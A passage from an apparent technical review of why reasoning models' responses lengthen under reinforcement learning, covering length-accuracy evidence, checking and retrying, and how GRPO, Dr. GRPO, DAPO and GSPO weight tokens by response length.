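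Accuracy and length both kept rising after the model had matched the fully worked version, and its later solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model first recovered the rare worked solutions from fine-tuning and later drew on its original pre-training. The runs with even fewer worked examples fit the first part of this account. With 1% worked solutions, responses grew in almost all runs, and the runs in which they didn't grow levelled off at low accuracy. With no worked solutions, only two starting points led to good accuracy. Length stayed flat in both, and those two models must have relied on something other than the fine-tuning examples.

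In the MATH experiments with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the models that had seen the fewest worked solutions gained the most from GRPO relative to where they began, and their responses grew longer. These results are less informative. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that Meta had already trained both models heavily on MATH, and some of the improved solutions look quite different from the fine-tuning data. The runs also eventually collapsed, which they attribute to too high a learning rate, and the published curves end before the collapse.

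### What the theorem assumes

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that the doubling occurs in a model simpler than a transformer, a series of linear predictors, one for each output position. Each predictor's inputs are the bits and tokens so far and certain products of pairs of them. The proof covers STaR with a strict reward that accepts a long solution only if every step is right. If the initial share of long solutions, $p$, is below 1/3, greedy decoding fails after pre-training and succeeds after a number of rounds proportional to $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. In the ideal recursion, a share of one in a thousand takes 9 rounds to pass 1/3, and one in a million takes 19.

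The number of rounds grows slowly, but the amount of sampling grows quickly. The STaR experiments generated 3,200 responses per round. If only one response in a million were long, a batch of that size would contain a long one about 0.3% of the time, and without one the recursion could not start. The theorem avoids this by letting the work per round grow with $1/p$. For the total work to stay manageable, the share of long responses may shrink no faster than a fixed power of $1/d$ as the problems get larger.

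The theorem can't show that real pre-training data have this structure, because it assumes that the data already contain correct long solutions to the same task, that the model learns them well, and that its short answers are pure guesses that further training doesn't improve. Web text also contains wrong long arguments and short answers that are right for good reasons, and nobody knows the share of usable long solutions for a typical competition problem. The mechanism also selects only among lengths that the model already produces. The parity models' responses stopped growing at 50 tokens, the length of the longest solution in their data. This mechanism alone could lengthen a language model's responses from hundreds of tokens to thousands only if the model at least occasionally wrote responses that long before reinforcement learning, and if those succeeded more often than the short ones.

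The experiments show that length can grow because long solutions are easier to learn. Earlier theoretical work emphasized that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer compute things it could not in a single step. That can't explain the parity results, since a transformer can represent parity in one step.

### The objection from shorter correct answers

The main objection is that correct responses are shorter than incorrect ones in most published measurements. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compares four models on three sets of questions. Two of the models, the R1-Distill pair, are small models that DeepSeek trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The other two, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Phi-4, are not long-reasoning models. MATH500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and MMLU-STEM contains multiple-choice science and mathematics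 questions. The table gives average lengths in tokens, with the number of responses in parentheses.

| Model | Answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | correct | 3,518 (3,314) | 7,462 (72) | 1,577 (9,756) |
| | incorrect | 11,519 (686) | 14,269 (168) | 3,431 (14,388) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | correct | 3,204 (1,858) | 6,953 (64) | 818 (6,121) |
| | incorrect | 10,436 (142) | 14,576 (56) | 1,377 (5,951) |
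| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | correct | 477 (5,946) | 779 (51) | 382 (27,279) |
| | incorrect | 815 (2,054) | 989 (429) | 460 (21,009) |
| Phi-4 | correct | 529 (6,397) | 932 (80) | 383 (11,417) |
| | incorrect | 1,107 (1,603) | 1,333 (400) | 406 (36,871) |

Incorrect answers are longer than correct ones in all twelve comparisons, from 1.06 times as long for Phi-4 on MMLU-STEM to 3.3 times as long for the smaller distilled model on MATH500. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that shorter answers tend to be more accurate, and that responses grow during training as a side effect of how the loss treats wrong answers. Under the covariance rule with equal token weights, training would shorten responses if incorrect answers were also longer within each problem.

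These averages pool all the problems in a set, however, which can hide even a large advantage of long attempts. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. On the easy problem, every response has 300 tokens and 90 are correct. On the hard problem, 50 responses have 1,000 tokens, of which 5 are correct, and 50 have 3,000 tokens, of which 15 are correct. A long response to the hard problem is therefore three times as likely to be correct as a short one.

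| | Correct responses | Average length | Incorrect responses | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90 | 300 | 10 | 300 |
| Hard problem | 20 | 2,500 | 80 | 1,875 |
| Both together | 110 | 700 | 90 | 1,700 |

In the pooled figures, correct responses are less than half as long as incorrect ones, but training on the correct responses would still lengthen the output. One round of STaR would raise the share of long attempts at the hard problem from 50% to 75%, adding 500 tokens to the average response to that problem, and would leave responses to the easy problem unchanged. Fatemi and colleagues' table is equally compatible with this kind of growth and with the opposite case, in which long attempts at the same problem fail more often than short ones.

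Truncation is another possible reason for long wrong answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested this on six sets of mathematics problems. Responses close to the limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but errors also became more common with length among complete responses well below the limit. That analysis also pools easy and hard problems, so difficulty could still account for the trend. The pattern varies between models, too. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' responses to the same MATH500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% among the longest responses, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% of its longest ones right, only a few points below its peak.

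### Comparisons within one problem

Several studies have compared many sampled responses to the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty. Most of them find that shorter responses are more accurate. *ShorterBetter* (2025) used 150 mathematics problems with 10 responses each, dropping the problems that a model always or never solved. Incorrect responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct ones to the same problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter one. Some of the extra length may come from repetition. In one example in the paper, the smaller model, given a budget of 16,000 tokens, lapsed into meaningless fragments and repeated the word "Wait" over and over.

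In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning models on 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 responses per question. They subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy before correlating length with accuracy. Longer responses were less accurate for most models on both sets, most consistently on the harder mathematics problems. Results on the easier mathematics problems were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer responses.

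Early mistakes may make a response both longer and more likely to be wrong. Feng and colleagues had another model mark the steps in abandoned lines of reasoning, and the share of these steps predicted errors better than length did. Accuracy also rose when they deleted the abandoned parts from incorrect responses and let the model continue, which suggests that failed attempts cause errors in the reasoning that follows. *Re²* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 128 responses per problem. Longer responses were less accurate at every level of difficulty it examined, and the further a model had followed a wrong line of reasoning, the less likely it was to recover.

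The reinforcement update follows the correlation between length and reward, whether or not length causes the errors.

In other comparisons, accuracy first rises with length and then falls. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ranked 10 responses to each question from shortest to longest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, accuracy was highest for the second-shortest response on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had further reinforcement learning, it was highest for the shortest on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. The best length was thus usually below the middle of the range, but not always the shortest. Su and colleagues cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens, and incorrect responses to MATH averaged more than 6,000, so truncation probably explains part of the drop in accuracy among the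 longest responses.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds a similar peak, measured before the paper's own training, on questions that a model solves only some of the time. Accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses or slightly below it, and fell as responses got longer or shorter. Length made little difference on questions that were easy or nearly impossible. The method may exaggerate the peak because it compares each response with the average length of the correct ones, and correct responses necessarily cluster around their own average. But the result also suggests which problems this mechanism could operate on, since GRPO learns only from questions with both correct and incorrect responses.

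Most of this evidence comes from models already trained by reinforcement learning, or on the outputs of such a model. Their responses are thousands of tokens long. If training has already lengthened responses to the point where more text no longer helps, the unusually long ones will mostly be those in which the model got stuck. This evidence counts against further growth by this mechanism in those models, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism operated at the start of training, when responses were a few hundred tokens long.

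In the most relevant comparison, from *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in length between correct and incorrect responses to the same question. They used four sets of problems and tested five ordinary instruction-tuned models and a group of reasoning models. The reasoning models' correct responses were shorter than their incorrect ones, especially on hard problems. For the ordinary models the difference was small, except for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME. The strong link between length and error therefore seems to come with training for reasoning, and it is a poor guide to how a model behaves before that training. But the ordinary models offer little support for the mechanism either, because when correct and incorrect responses are about the same length, rewarding correctness does little to favor longer responses.

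The mechanism could still produce large growth from such a model if its rare long responses succeed more often. Suppose that 99% of responses to a problem have 500 tokens and succeed 30% of the time, and 1% have 3,000 tokens and succeed 45% of the time. Correct responses are then only about 18 tokens longer on average than incorrect ones, which would be easy to miss. But if the same pattern holds for new problems and the success rates stay fixed, the odds of a long response grow by half each round. After ten rounds, about 37% of responses are long, and the average length has grown from 525 tokens to about 1,420. These numbers are invented, and Wang and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, not the base models that runs like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's start from. Testing the idea would require sampling thousands of responses to each problem from a base model to estimate how often its rare long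 attempts succeed.

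## Checking and retrying on hard problems

In the parity task, a long solution follows a fixed procedure that works the first time. On a hard competition problem, the first approach often fails, and the model can use extra tokens to check a step, drop a failing approach, or try another. Response length then depends on how many attempts the model makes before one passes its own check.

### Why further attempts can pay

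Retrying helps most when an answer is easier to check than to find. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Making 83 from 3, 8 and 25 takes some searching, but confirming that 3 × 25 + 8 = 83 takes one line. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verification–generation gap" for the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to find them.

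In the simplest model of checking and retrying, each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, and checking is perfect. The response ends at the first correct attempt, or after $k$ attempts. It fails only if all $k$ attempts fail, so accuracy is $1-p^k$. With $p=0.9$, one attempt gives 10% accuracy, ten give 65% and twenty give 88%. Without the ability to check, more attempts help little, because the model still has to pick one answer, and a random pick is right 10% of the time however many candidates there are. Accuracy can then rise only if $p$ falls.

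This model also weakens the objection that longer responses don't improve accuracy because correct answers tend to be shorter. With a limit of ten attempts, correct responses take 4.6 attempts on average, while every wrong response uses all ten. Correct responses are therefore shorter, even though allowing more attempts raises accuracy.

The difference can also vanish. Suppose that, instead of a fixed limit, there is a fixed chance of stopping after each failed attempt. For attempts that succeed 10% of the time, an original calculation gives:

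| Chance of stopping after a failed attempt | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 |

Within each row, correct and incorrect responses have the same average length, so the covariance rule predicts no growth. But the rule treats each whole response as a separate option, while a language model uses the same parameters each time it stops or continues. In this example, every incorrect response stops after a failed attempt, and no correct response does. Training therefore makes the model less likely to stop after a failed attempt, which increases both accuracy and length. Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to the same problem can miss this mechanism.

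### Countdown and multiplication

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.2 3B. For Countdown, they started from a version that Gandhi and colleagues had fine-tuned in a study of reasoning behaviours, and used 40,000 problems with three to six numbers. They trained it with limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose with the limit, and responses grew noticeably longer. Models trained under the shorter limits also kept solving more problems when given 8 to 16 times as many tokens at test time.

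The contrasting task was to multiply two five-digit numbers without tools. The only way to check a whole solution is to repeat the multiplication or do a division, which is about as hard as solving the problem. The starting model seldom checked its work. Accuracy improved when the token limit rose from 1,024 to 2,048, but not when it rose to 4,096, and response length fluctuated well below the limit. Even 16 times as many tokens at test time raised accuracy by no more than about 2%.

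Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on multiplication solutions that check intermediate products, which they generated with GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, responses grew and extra tokens at test time helped, much as on Countdown. This is good evidence that growth depends on what the model can already do, but weaker evidence that checking is the ability that matters, because the fine-tuning also exposed the model to longer solutions and perhaps to better multiplication. Separating these effects would require fine-tuning another model on equally long solutions without checks.

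The Countdown model also learned to use its failed attempts. After training, it was less likely to repeat its previous attempt, and its choice of the next one became more certain as failures accumulated. Several attempts within one response also increasingly outperformed the same number spread over separate responses. The formula $1-p^k$ therefore doesn't fully describe the extra attempts, because it assumes they are independent guesses.

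### Masking the updates from wrong answers

To find out what drives the growth, Setlur and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with GRPOMask, a variant that sets the updates from wrong answers to zero. Both versions averaged the loss over tokens, so length normalization can't explain the difference between them.

On Countdown problems with five numbers, the number of attempts, response length and accuracy all rose over 90 steps of GRPO training. When updates from wrong answers were masked, attempts and length levelled off and accuracy was lower. On DMath, a set of mathematics problems drawn from the DeepScaleR training data, the number of attempts fell under masking. In multiplication, the model that had learned to check made more checks as ordinary training progressed, but not under masking. The original multiplication model's number of checks did not grow and was similar with and without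 masking.

Setlur and colleagues attribute longer responses to updates from wrong answers, which make the end token less likely. In a model that can check its work, they argue, much of the probability taken from the end token goes to starting another check or attempt. Updates from correct responses, by contrast, teach the model to finish within the length of those responses.

The plateau under masking is still somewhat surprising, because training on correct responses alone was enough to make responses longer in the parity task. It should also be enough in the stopping example above, since correct responses never stop after a failed attempt. The difference may arise because many correct responses succeed on the first attempt, so they contain no example of continuing after a failure. As a side effect, masking also made the model's next-token choices much less varied, and more responses on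 DMath ended in endlessly repeated text. This loss of variety may partly explain the lower accuracy and the plateau.

A small simulation shows how length might later fall. At each step, a policy either stops or chooses among 100 actions, one of them correct. It starts out likely to stop and very unlikely to choose the correct action. When training included failed attempts, the average length rose from 15 actions to 45. Once the policy sampled the correct action often enough, it learned to choose it directly, and length fell while reward rose. When training excluded failures, neither length nor reward improved. The simulation divides each loss by length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of failures as well as the language-model runs do. Setlur and colleagues did not see the later fall in their language models, and suggest that direct routes to the answer are much harder for those models to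 find.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If training amplifies checking and retrying, base models should already do both occasionally. Liu and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-V3-Base and several smaller base models, using 500 MATH questions. They left out "wait", which DeepSeek had counted, because it produced too many false positives. Instead, they searched for 15 more specific phrases, such as "double-check" and "go over the steps", and counted a response only if GPT-4o-mini also judged it reflective. Even "check again" doesn't always indicate reflection, as one solution used it to describe trying successive values of a variable as part of its method. By this count, DeepSeek-V3-Base still produced what Liu and colleagues call a decent amount of self-reflection.

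Reflection may be rare before reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it occurring spontaneously in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's MATH500 responses, far less than in models distilled from ones trained by reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested for reflection more directly by giving models reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and measuring whether they could still solve the task. It observed reflection in partly trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, long before any reinforcement learning.

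Not everyone agrees that self-verification is inherited from the base model. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" through the training of base models, cites a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale. It objects that the report doesn't give the base model's rate of self-verification, so readers can't tell whether the behaviour was new or had been rare and became common. Reinforcement learning could have amplified a behaviour that was rare at first, as long as the model sometimes produced it during training.

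More reflection does not always mean better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight responses, sampled 100 more responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. But a model may reflect more often when its work is going badly, in which case reflective responses could be less accurate even if each check helps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also solves about 96% of MATH-500, which leaves little room for improvement. Reflection is therefore not a reliable sign of a correct answer, but it may still help during training or on harder problems.

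On the same 500 questions, Liu and colleagues also found that correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, so an effect that lengthens only incorrect responses cannot account for the whole increase. Part of the growth among correct responses may come from hard questions that only DeepSeek-R1-Zero gets right.

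### Whether length itself raises accuracy

The Countdown results support the claim that useful exploration takes tokens. The tokens that training adds may still not be useful exploration, and a rise in both length and accuracy during a run isn't enough to establish that they are.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Average response length rose from about 500 tokens to 2,000 within 1,000 steps. By the end of training, average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people had risen from 19% to 89%. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards, but those containing "recheck" or the spelling "reevaluate" earned lower ones. Because two spellings of the same word had opposite results, word counts like these are weak evidence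 of what a check contributes.

Xie and colleagues also compared two other runs that used the same algorithm and base model. In one, responses became slightly shorter while validation accuracy and reward rose substantially. In the other, responses kept growing but neither accuracy nor reward improved. They conclude that the change in length is probably a by-product of training, not a cause of better reasoning. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because the runs also differed in their hyperparameters and in the difficulty of their training data. Harder puzzles alone could have made the second run's responses longer and its progress slower. The two runs do show that growth in response length is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to improve.

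*Magistral* (2025), by the French AI company Mistral, examines how reward and response length relate to changes in a model's weights. Mistral applied principal component analysis to checkpoints saved while it trained a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and found the two directions in which the weights had varied most. It then moved the final weights by different amounts along these directions and had each resulting model answer the same 512 prompts 16 times. Reward and length increased together along what Mistral calls a "length" direction, until responses ran into the length penalty and the maximum length. Between average lengths of 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward before the penalty rose with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length added roughly the same amount of reward.

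*Magistral* presents this as evidence that longer responses are the main source of the model's improvement. Using the same prompts for every model removes the effect of a changing data mix. But the directions come from the training run, in which reward and length both rose, so moving the weights along them may change how well the model reasons as well as how much it writes. The gain could come from better reasoning that takes more tokens, with no benefit from length alone.

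*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared policies from otherwise matched training runs with different length-control settings. The comparison covered three starting models, four sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems. In many of these combinations, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. With Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best policy trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the policy trained without one scored 19.5% at more than 12,000. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, the policy trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalized one, or slightly better.

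As responses grew longer, the most common answer among many samples was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising. Suppose a policy answers one problem correctly 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to the second problem 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. A policy that reasons longer might be right 70% and 45% of the time, with no wrong answer as common as the correct one. Its most common answer is then right on both problems, although its average accuracy is only 57.5%. Nohara and colleagues measured the same pattern in their longest-reasoning policies, whose most common answers were correct more often even though their samples were more scattered.

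This result suggests that some of the reasoning beyond the accuracy peak may be useful. It may help the model find an answer on difficult problems, but it may also give individual responses more chances to go wrong. The runs don't fully isolate the effect of length, because a length penalty changes which responses the training favours as well as how long they are.

### Forcing and capping length without retraining

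Experiments on a fixed model avoid the differences between training runs. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies usually found the same pattern, in which accuracy rises and then falls as responses get longer. The fall is harder to interpret than the rise.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced a 32-billion-parameter R1 model to reason for different lengths. Accuracy was 53.8% with 6,000–8,000 tokens of reasoning and 48.2% with 12,000–16,000. When the model reached those lengths without intervention, accuracy fell similarly, from 54.2% to 47.3%. This suggests that the forcing method did not cause the decline, although problem difficulty could still explain the decline in unforced reasoning. On MATH-500, the best reasoning budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

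*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measured how much the mix of problems matters. Responses to easy problems finish early, so accuracy among those still running can fall without any answer getting worse. When the paper followed the same responses across all budgets, accuracy stayed flat or rose. On the two hardest levels of MATH-500, only 9 of 262 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, or 3.4%, had a correct answer early on and a wrong one at the end. A 7-billion-parameter model had the same rate. *When More Thinking Hurts* used a different model, for which overthinking may still be a larger problem, but a falling accuracy curve can't establish that unless the problems stay the same across budgets.

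Capping response length can overstate how many tokens a model needs. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), responses to GSM8K problems that finished within 512 tokens were right 99.0% of the time, while those that hit the cap were right only 31.8% of the time. The cut-off responses were probably to harder problems, and some had not yet stated an answer. Accuracy lost under a cap therefore shows that the model needed room to finish in its usual style, not that every missing token was necessary. When Setlur and colleagues cut off the outputs of open reasoning models at different lengths on AIME 2025, accuracy generally rose up to about 16,000 tokens but rose little between 16,000 and 32,000.

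Asking for more reasoning in the prompt may not change how long the reasoning is. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a request for 256 tokens produced 433, and models used fewer tokens than requested when the budget was large. Accuracy stayed flat across the requested budgets, between 94.0% and 97.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since the requests hardly controlled length, the flat accuracy is not evidence that length is irrelevant.

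Added reasoning clearly helped in at least one setting. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took solutions to olympiad problems that two models had cut short when the prompt contained a lot of other text. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the same reasoning made both models continue and improved their accuracy. Accuracy improved more when the other text was removed before the models continued. Here the extra tokens were for checking reasoning that was unusually short for those models.

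Training a model to search works better than prolonging its responses. Setlur and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens and tested it with up to 32,000. With the larger budget, its accuracy improved considerably more than that of a model forced to continue by adding "Wait" two to eight times. Their model had learned when to check and what to try next, which adding "Wait" doesn't teach.

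Training can also lengthen responses that have no errors to correct. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, found that responses kept growing during training even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. It calls this "length inertia". The extra tokens could not have raised accuracy on these questions, but they may have come from a habit that helped on harder problems.

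## Dividing the loss by response length

Checking and retrying lengthen responses because the extra text sometimes earns a reward. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed that some of the growth is unrelated to useful text and instead comes from GRPO's division of the loss by response length.

### A weaker penalty per token

The original GRPO divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in that response. If two wrong answers to the same problem both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The update therefore pushes the short answer's tokens down ten times as hard. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy becomes more likely to produce long responses when it answers wrongly. Correct answers have positive advantages, so tokens in short ones get a stronger push upwards,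 and the policy becomes more likely to produce short responses when it answers correctly.

One objection is that the long answer has ten times as many tokens, each penalized a tenth as much, so the penalties add up to −1 for both answers and it isn't obvious that the loss favours either. Without dividing by length, the totals would be −100 and −1,000.

The objection fails because length depends on the choice between stopping and continuing, and most of those tokens have no part in that choice. Suppose that the two answers share their first 99 tokens. At the 100th, the short answer emits the end token and the long one continues, and the model does each half the time. In a model with separate logits at each point in the text, the short answer lowers the logit for stopping by 0.005 and raises the one for continuing by the same amount. The long answer does the reverse, but only by 0.0005. On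 average, the logit for stopping falls by 0.00225 and the one for continuing rises by the same amount. The penalties on the long answer's other 900 tokens affect only what the model writes after it has continued, so they can't make it stop at token 100.

The same reasoning applies wherever some wrong answers end and others continue, because those that end there are always the shorter ones. If all tokens had equal weight, the pushes towards stopping and continuing would cancel on average at each such point. Liu and colleagues' argument therefore holds for wrong answers, at least if we ignore the effects of shared parameters. But the average response need not grow. In the earlier example with answers of 100 and 300 tokens, correct answers shrank by as much as wrong ones grew.

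Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO implementations of three open-source training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl) and two projects that replicated DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). The practice is older than GRPO, and they suspect that it comes from pre-training, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a block divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so the same operation gives each token in a longer response less weight.

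Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses grew under PPO with a reward for correctness alone, but its code normalizes the loss by length, so it is not an example of growth without length normalization. Libraries also change, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues described token-level averaging as the default in verl. Finding out how a run weighted its tokens therefore requires checking the code and its version, because the algorithm's name does not specify the weighting.

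### Experiments with Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation. In code, the new loss divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of the number of tokens in the response. The result is the ordinary policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline.

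They compared the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, using questions from the MATH training set. At first, reward and response length rose together under both. When the reward gains slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited response length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

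Dividing the loss by length can't explain the early rise under Dr. GRPO, which gave all tokens equal weight. Responses could have grown because longer attempts succeeded more often or because the model checked its work more. The later growth under GRPO is better evidence for the effect of the division, because it brought little additional reward and the excess length appeared in wrong answers, where the division should cause it.

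Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast with Llama-3.2-3B, which was weak at mathematics until they gave it further pre-training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length increased together, and they warn that this could be mistaken for long reasoning emerging in Llama models. Under Dr. GRPO, the model improved but its responses grew much less. Its average accuracy on the five benchmarks under Dr. GRPO rose from 6.0% to 14.8% for a version pre-trained on mathematical text, and from 0.1% to 20.7% for a version that had also seen questions joined to their answers.

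*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees with Liu and colleagues about the direction of the bias, but notes that Dr. GRPO reduces it while making gradients noisier. With equal token weights, a long response contributes a sum of thousands of terms, and nothing scales that sum down.

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation, so we can't attribute the difference in these experiments to the division by length alone. Dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse the direction of change on a single problem, but it could lengthen responses overall if it gives more weight to problems where longer responses get higher rewards. Two later papers change how the loss weights long responses but still divide by the standard deviation. One, by Huang and colleagues, mainly compares accuracy. *Length-Unbiased Sequence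 Policy Optimization* reports response lengths, and in its experiments, removing the division by length made responses longer.

### Token-level averaging and a reversed account

DAPO's token-level averaging adds up the loss over all tokens in the group and divides the sum by the number of tokens. The table shows three rules applied to the two wrong answers above. For simplicity, the token-level average covers only these two answers, and Dr. GRPO's constant is 3,000.

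| Rule | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Totals for the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 and −1 |
| Token-level averaging | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | −0.09 and −0.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.0003 | −0.0003 | −0.03 and −0.33 |

Token-level averaging and Dr. GRPO both give tokens in short and long responses to the same problem equal weight. But when the average is taken over one group, token-level averaging divides the loss by the group's total number of tokens, so each token counts for less on problems that draw longer responses. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

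*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, describes the bias in reverse. According to its chapter on averaging the loss, token-level averaging rewards length because long responses dominate the batch and long wrong answers spread their penalty over many tokens. Verma recommends averaging within each response first and then across responses, and presents this as the fix for the bias that Dr. GRPO was built to remove. But averaging within each response first is the original GRPO rule, which Dr. GRPO removed.

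An earlier chapter of the guide gives Liu and colleagues' account, in which the original GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. To reconcile the two chapters, Verma suggests that DAPO's token-level loss isn't necessarily the same as the library default that the later chapter warns about. But the code in the later chapter divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens. Huang and colleagues write DAPO's rule the same way, except that their total covers one group.

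The table shows that Liu and colleagues are right about the direction of the effect. A long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token only when the loss is divided by that answer's length. Verma is correct that long responses carry more total weight under token-level averaging, but when a response is wrong, that weight penalizes it. A developer who switched to averaging within each response to keep wrong answers short would weaken the per-token penalty on long ones and let them grow.

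Verma's advice could still shorten responses in some cases. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, the correct ones have 100 or 500 tokens equally often, and the wrong ones all have 200. Correct answers are longer on average, so by the covariance rule token-level averaging lengthens the output. Dividing by length shortens the output, because the 100-token correct answers get by far the strongest push. Before changing the rule, a developer would need to compare the lengths of correct and wrong responses to the same problems.

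### GSPO, LUSPO and clipping

Zheng and colleagues introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in 2025 to make training more stable, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. In these models, the ratio between a token's new and old probability can swing widely from one update to the next. GSPO replaces the separate ratios with one for the whole response:

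$$
s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}
$$

It then averages $\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)$ over the group. This objective contains no separate factor $1/|o_i|$, but the exponent brings one into the gradient. Let $g_{i,t}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $o_{i,t}$. Leaving out clipping, the gradient of the objective is

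$$
\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{s_i\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}g_{i,t}\right].
$$

The exponent also makes GSPO's ratio understate how much the probability of a long response has changed. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, a 100-token response becomes 1.1 times as likely and a 1,000-token response 2.7 times as likely, but GSPO's ratio is 1.001 for both. *ReSPO* (2026) calls this a second kind of length dependence, because the strength of GSPO's correction for sampling from an older policy varies with response length.

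*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* compared GRPO with GSPO on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, changing only the loss. Responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Both losses divide by response length, so the division cannot explain the difference by itself. The two gradients are identical on the first update on each batch, when every ratio equals 1. Training used batches of 128 problems and mini-batches of 16. If the mini-batch size also counts problems, each batch gives eight updates, and the gradients can differ on the last seven.

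The paper attributes the shortening to clipping. GRPO drops a token from the gradient when that token's ratio moves too far from 1, whereas GSPO uses the ratio of the whole response and drops all its tokens together. The limits were 0.2% below 1 and 0.25% above it. Training lowers the ratio of wrong responses and raises that of correct ones, so wrong responses reach their limit sooner and more of them are dropped. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

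In the earlier example with 100- and 300-token answers, dividing by length left the average length unchanged to first order when the update included both correct and wrong answers. With the smaller step size used there ($\eta=3$), the average would fall by about half a token in one step if the updates from wrong answers disappeared, and rise by the same amount if the updates from correct answers disappeared instead.

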